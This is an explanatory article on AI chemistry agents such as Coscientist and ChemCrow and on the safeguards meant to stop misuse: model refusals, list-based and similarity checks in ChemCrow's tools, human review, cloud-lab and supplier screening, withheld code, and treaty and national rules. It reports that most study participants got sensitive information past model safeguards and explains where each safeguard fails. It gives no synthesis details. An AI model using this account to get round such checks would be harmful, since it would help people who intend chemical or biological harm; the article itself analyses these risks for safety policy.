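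A paper published in November 2026 weakened that reading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original coding of the DNA assembly task suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, which puts the success rate among those who chose correctly at 41%. Much of what had looked like clumsiness was therefore a failure to choose correctly, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

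AI already helps novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Some tasks lasted up to 13 hours. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The UK institute, which checked plans in a laboratory, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

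These numbers don't transfer to chemistry. Gupta and colleagues ran the same study design in four fields, got different results, and concluded that evaluators must test each field separately. Growing cells and running a chemical reaction require different manual skills, and controls on precursors are an obstacle in chemistry that takes a different form in biology. In chemistry too, though, AI probably helps most with finding, choosing and planning, and least with work done by hand.

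Coscientist was designed to take over some of the work done by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two novice studies from February 2026 and identifies a case that neither covered, in which a novice uses AI to design a protocol and a cloud lab's staff or robots carry it out. The novice would then avoid most of the practical difficulties that Hong and colleagues observed. As of March 2026 researchers had hardly studied this arrangement, although Boiko and colleagues had built a version of it for chemistry three years earlier. A person using it for harm would still need the materials and a laboratory willing to run the order.

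## Where the safeguards should be

A laboratory can stop a harmful synthesis by declining the order. The company behind the language model, the agent's programmer and the chemical supplier can also stop it. Boiko and colleagues wanted several of them to do more, but did not want the research to stop. Gomes said in Duffy's announcement that the benefits of AI-enabled science "far outweigh the negatives", but that researchers have a responsibility to "provide solutions and fail-safes".

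In *Breaking Boundaries*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution after the *Nature* paper, he opposed any attempt to curtail the development of language models, because he thinks tools are neither good nor bad and everything depends on the user's intent. He also said that worry about the system had disturbed his sleep for months.

The preprint closes with four recommendations, which Boiko and colleagues present as the least that chemists and AI developers should do:

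- Human review: specialists approve potentially sensitive experiments and oversee what the agent does in the physical world.
- Recognition of harmful new compounds: a separate machine-learning model examines structures for likely harm before the agent works on them.
- Reliable data: someone keeps the agent's web sources and equipment manuals accurate and up to date.
- System security: encryption and access controls protect the system from intruders, tampering and misuse.

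Reliable data prevents accidents and wasted experiments, but unlike the other safeguards, it does nothing to stop a user who means harm, and it would improve that user's plans too. In a 2025 article from Carnegie Mellon University, Gomes recommended connecting models to specialised tools and databases because a small error in how a model represents a molecule can change the whole result.

Human reviewers can miss problems too, even though human review sounds like the safest of the four safeguards. In October 2026 the chemistry company Molecule.one and Google combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one's system, Maria, to look for a new reaction. The system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists checked and corrected the plan before the laboratory ran it. Neither the chemists nor the AI noticed that two of the starting materials were incompatible in most of the experiments,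 according to InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026). That chemistry was harmless, and checking for danger is a different job, but reviewers still have a lot to read when a system can produce hundreds of experiments in half an hour.

### The model and its developer

Boiko and colleagues addressed their strongest appeal to AI companies, asking OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic for "the strongest possible efforts" on safety. They also called on physical scientists to help.

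Putting a safeguard in the model is attractive because one developer's work then covers every agent built on it, including agents whose builders never thought about chemical weapons. Coscientist's two immediate refusals presumably came from a safeguard of this kind, trained into GPT-4.

A model has little information about a request besides its text. A licensed pharmaceutical chemist and an unlicensed person can type the same sentence, and the model can't check which of them is typing. Its developer therefore has to accept that it will sometimes refuse legitimate chemists and sometimes help people it shouldn't. The refusal rates in Boiko's 2026 benchmark show that developers have struck this balance very differently.

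Companies also use measures other than refusals. OpenAI's usage policies ban using its services to develop, obtain or use chemical weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons Development and CBRNE*, an automated summary of the policies. The ban gives OpenAI grounds to close an account once someone notices the misuse. Some companies also test for chemical risk before release, as Amazon did in its uplift study.

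None of these measures is reliable enough on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for the UK government, recommends layering several approaches. These include incident reporting and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### Checks in the agent's tools

An agent's builder can add checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, as Bran and colleagues did in ChemCrow. Several of the agent's 18 tools are for safety. By the time its paper came out in a journal in 2024, ChemCrow had made an insect repellent and three catalysts on an IBM robot platform.

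| Safeguard | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled-chemical check | The OPCW's three schedules and the Australia Group's list of weapons precursors | Stops the agent if the molecule is on a list; warns if it closely resembles one that is |
| Explosives check | Hazard ratings in PubChem, a public chemical database | Gives a warning or an error |
| Safety summary | PubChem, with GPT-4 filling gaps and stating where it has done so | Describes dangers to the operator, the environment and society |
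| Permission | The user | Asks for approval before the robot starts |

The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The first two checks run automatically whenever a user asks how to make a molecule.

For a molecule that isn't on the lists, the software measures how much it resembles those that are. It breaks each structure into small features and calculates a score called the Tanimoto similarity:

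similarity = c ÷ (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. Two molecules with 20 features each, 10 of them shared, score 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. Two molecules with identical features score 1. ChemCrow issues its warning when the score passes a set threshold.

This design addresses two weaknesses that the tests on Coscientist exposed. Coscientist's late refusals depended on what it found online, whereas a fixed check gives the same answer for a given structure every time. ChemCrow has a tool that converts names and registry numbers into structures, so the result should depend less on how the user identifies the substance.

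The similarity score also partly meets the preprint's recommendation on new compounds. It is a rough guide, because a molecule can resemble a weapon without being toxic, so a chemist who works on harmless relatives of listed compounds will see many warnings. The lists cover weapons and their precursors, so for ordinary illicit drugs ChemCrow relies on the safety summary, which reports whether a substance is a known controlled chemical. The permission step lets the user catch the agent's mistakes, so it protects against accidents but not against deliberate misuse.

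Bran and colleagues were less worried than Boiko and colleagues. They wrote that ChemCrow carries much the same risks as the separate open-source tools it combines, so extensive protections "are not currently essential", though developers should consider them if new tools add notable risks. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that ChemCrow is useful partly because combining the tools lowers the barrier for non-experts. If it lowers the barrier for well-meaning students, it presumably also lowers it for people who intend harm.

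Gomes and MacKnight have since questioned the use of lists in a neighbouring field, AI models trained on biological data, in a paper with researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing whether such a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible, and advises against building the tests around listed pathogens. Lists make rules easy to follow and remain useful for controlling exports and access to whole organisms. But they adapt slowly to new technology and can give "an unwarranted sense of security".

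The same criticism applies to the 2023 tests on Coscientist, which used compounds from existing lists. A capability test in chemistry would instead measure whether the system could, for example, judge the toxicity of an unfamiliar molecule or work out how to synthesize it.

Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to start with the abilities that could lead to pandemics, because harm from toxins and from germs that don't spread is "self-limited". By that reasoning, chemical weapons would be a lower priority, whereas they were one of the two main concerns in the preprint.

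### Cloud labs and chemical suppliers

Boiko and colleagues argue that "fully monitored cloud labs remain a safer choice than simply remote-connected machines". A cloud-lab company can screen users' requests, monitor the work and intervene, whereas a robot on a private bench runs any valid code it receives. Coscientist ran its coupling reactions on a private robot in Gomes's laboratory.

The argument is plausible, but the preprint does not test it. No cloud lab received any of the four hazardous plans, so none had a chance to catch them.

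Another reason Gomes gave in the podcast for trusting cloud labs is that they record everything, so a company can trace who ordered each experiment and what happened in it. These records would probably help investigators after an attack more than they would help prevent one, though knowing they exist may deter some people. Gomes also said that Emerald Cloud Lab had its own safety checks, but called the protection "definitely not enough". He disclosed that he was Emerald's AI scientific expert, so he had no obvious reason to play down its checks.

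The checks he described were Emerald's own, and he mentioned no common standard that cloud labs had to meet. Cloud labs must obey the same drug and weapons laws as any other laboratory, but forbidding certain work is different from requiring a company to check each order for signs of it.

Suppliers have more practice at this, because they already apply the controls on precursors that Jogalekar emphasises. Ordinary purchases show how such controls work. The marketplace Chemspace marks some of its products as restricted, based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, US drug law, European rules on dual-use goods and a Californian law on toxic substances, according to Chemspace's *Restricted and controlled substances*. (ChemCrow looks up its prices in the same marketplace.)

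Some purchases also require an explanation. According to UC Santa Barbara's *DEA List I California Precursor Chemicals*, researchers there who need certain drug precursors must order them from one named supplier, fill in its form, and sign a letter stating how much they want, what it is for, how long it will last and how they will store it. The supplier therefore knows the buyer's name and institution, information that a language model lacks when it answers an anonymous request. The rules delay buyers and add paperwork, though almost all of them have legitimate reasons.

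Such questions arise every day at Onepot AI, the South San Francisco company where Boiko now works. It makes small molecules to order, mainly for drug discovery. *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 3.4 billion molecules that the company expects it can make from purchasable ingredients using seven reactions. One is the Suzuki coupling that Coscientist ran in 2023. An AI chemist called Phil developed the procedures by designing experiments, running them on the company's equipment and analysing the results. The fastest order, for 30 compounds, took five business days.

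Onepot filters out ingredients that are highly reactive, isotopically labelled or very heavy, and it buys from suppliers whose performance it has checked. It also gives each molecule in the catalogue two risk scores, which cover the chance that a supplier or a reaction will fail, not the risk of misuse. Tyrin and colleagues describe no screening of customers or products for weapons or controlled drugs. A paper about a catalogue isn't necessarily where a company would set out its security policy, so the omission doesn't show that Onepot has none.

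This is more pressing for Onepot than for a traditional supplier because, according to API Evangelist's October 2026 profile *Onepot*, customers' software can place orders directly. The profile rates the service at only 3 out of 100 for use by AI agents. Still, when a program places an order, no salesperson has a chance to ask what the compound is for, so the company would have to build that question into its own system.

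### Withholding the code

Boiko and colleagues withheld their code and prompts in April 2023, citing safety concerns, but said they would release both with later versions of the work. Gomes said on the podcast that a version of Coscientist was on the software-sharing site GitHub, but that many of the parts that worried him most were "certainly not available anywhere". When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked what would make him comfortable releasing the rest, Gomes said he didn't know. This appears to be his latest public account of the matter.

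Withholding code gives developers and governments time to prepare, but in this case it probably didn't give them much. A competent programmer could build something similar from the preprint's explanation of the design, and ChemCrow's developers arrived at a similar design independently. Gomes said in the podcast that his group had to write tools that soon became standard. The parts that remain private may be harder to reproduce, but only the people who have seen them can judge.

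Keeping technical documentation hard to find can be an uncertain safeguard. While testing GPT-4 before its release, Labenz asked it to write code for Emerald's cloud lab. It made up a realistic-looking language, and he could find no documentation to correct it. In the interview, he suggested to Gomes that keeping the manuals out of easy reach might have been prudent. Gomes answered that most of the documentation, perhaps all of it, was online when his group started.

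Secrecy also hinders safety research, as it did with the 2023 tests. Bran and colleagues favour open science because it lets the research community provide oversight and feedback. They published the records of ChemCrow's runs, and ChemCrow too has a version on GitHub.

In their April 2023 preprint, Boiko and Gomes gave safety as their only reason for keeping the code private. Private code can also have commercial value, and by December 2023 they were building a start-up to commercialise the technology, according to The Bradford Era.

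### Treaties and national rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments and requires them to pass criminal laws that apply to individuals, as the United States did in 1998. The convention doesn't depend on lists, so it covers more than ChemCrow's check or a supplier's catalogue. Its weakness is that criminal laws mostly take effect after someone has begun to break them. The treaty, which dates from 1993, also places no specific duties on AI developers.

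The OPCW has spent about two years studying what AI means for its work. In April 2024 it held a meeting of experts with IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group. That October it held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on AI's risks and opportunities, and a temporary working group on AI began its mandate on 1 January 2025, according to the OPCW (2025). The group of 15 experts published its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026.

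The group had to establish what people can newly do with AI, according to a presentation by the OPCW (2026). It also had to consider responsible use, signs of misuse, and how AI could help the organisation itself. One of its four subgroups dealt with the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals, which covers systems like Coscientist. The group reported through the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which only gives advice, so member states would have to create any new obligation.

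US policy on AI models has moved back and forth. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing federal agencies to develop standard tests for dangerous capabilities. A main concern was that a model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical and other weapons. The order also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ calculations. This rule would not have covered Coscientist, because its builders trained no model of their own.

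Gomes called the order "a very good path forward" in the podcast, and Stoughton reports that he was one of several researchers who advised the government on such efforts. He thought good rules have to start from an understanding of what AI can and can't do. His Carnegie Mellon University staff profile, *Gabe Gomes*, lists the White House science office and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the bodies he has advised. It also lists him as a co-founder of eνals, a consultancy that evaluates how well AI models handle science.

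The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The US AI Safety Institute was still in place that May, according to Pannu and colleagues. They also note that the European Union's AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research, which could matter for laboratory agents.

The older US laws on drugs, precursors and chemical weapons apply whether or not a person used AI. They control materials and conduct, and enforcing them depends on people who can find what others have hidden. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.
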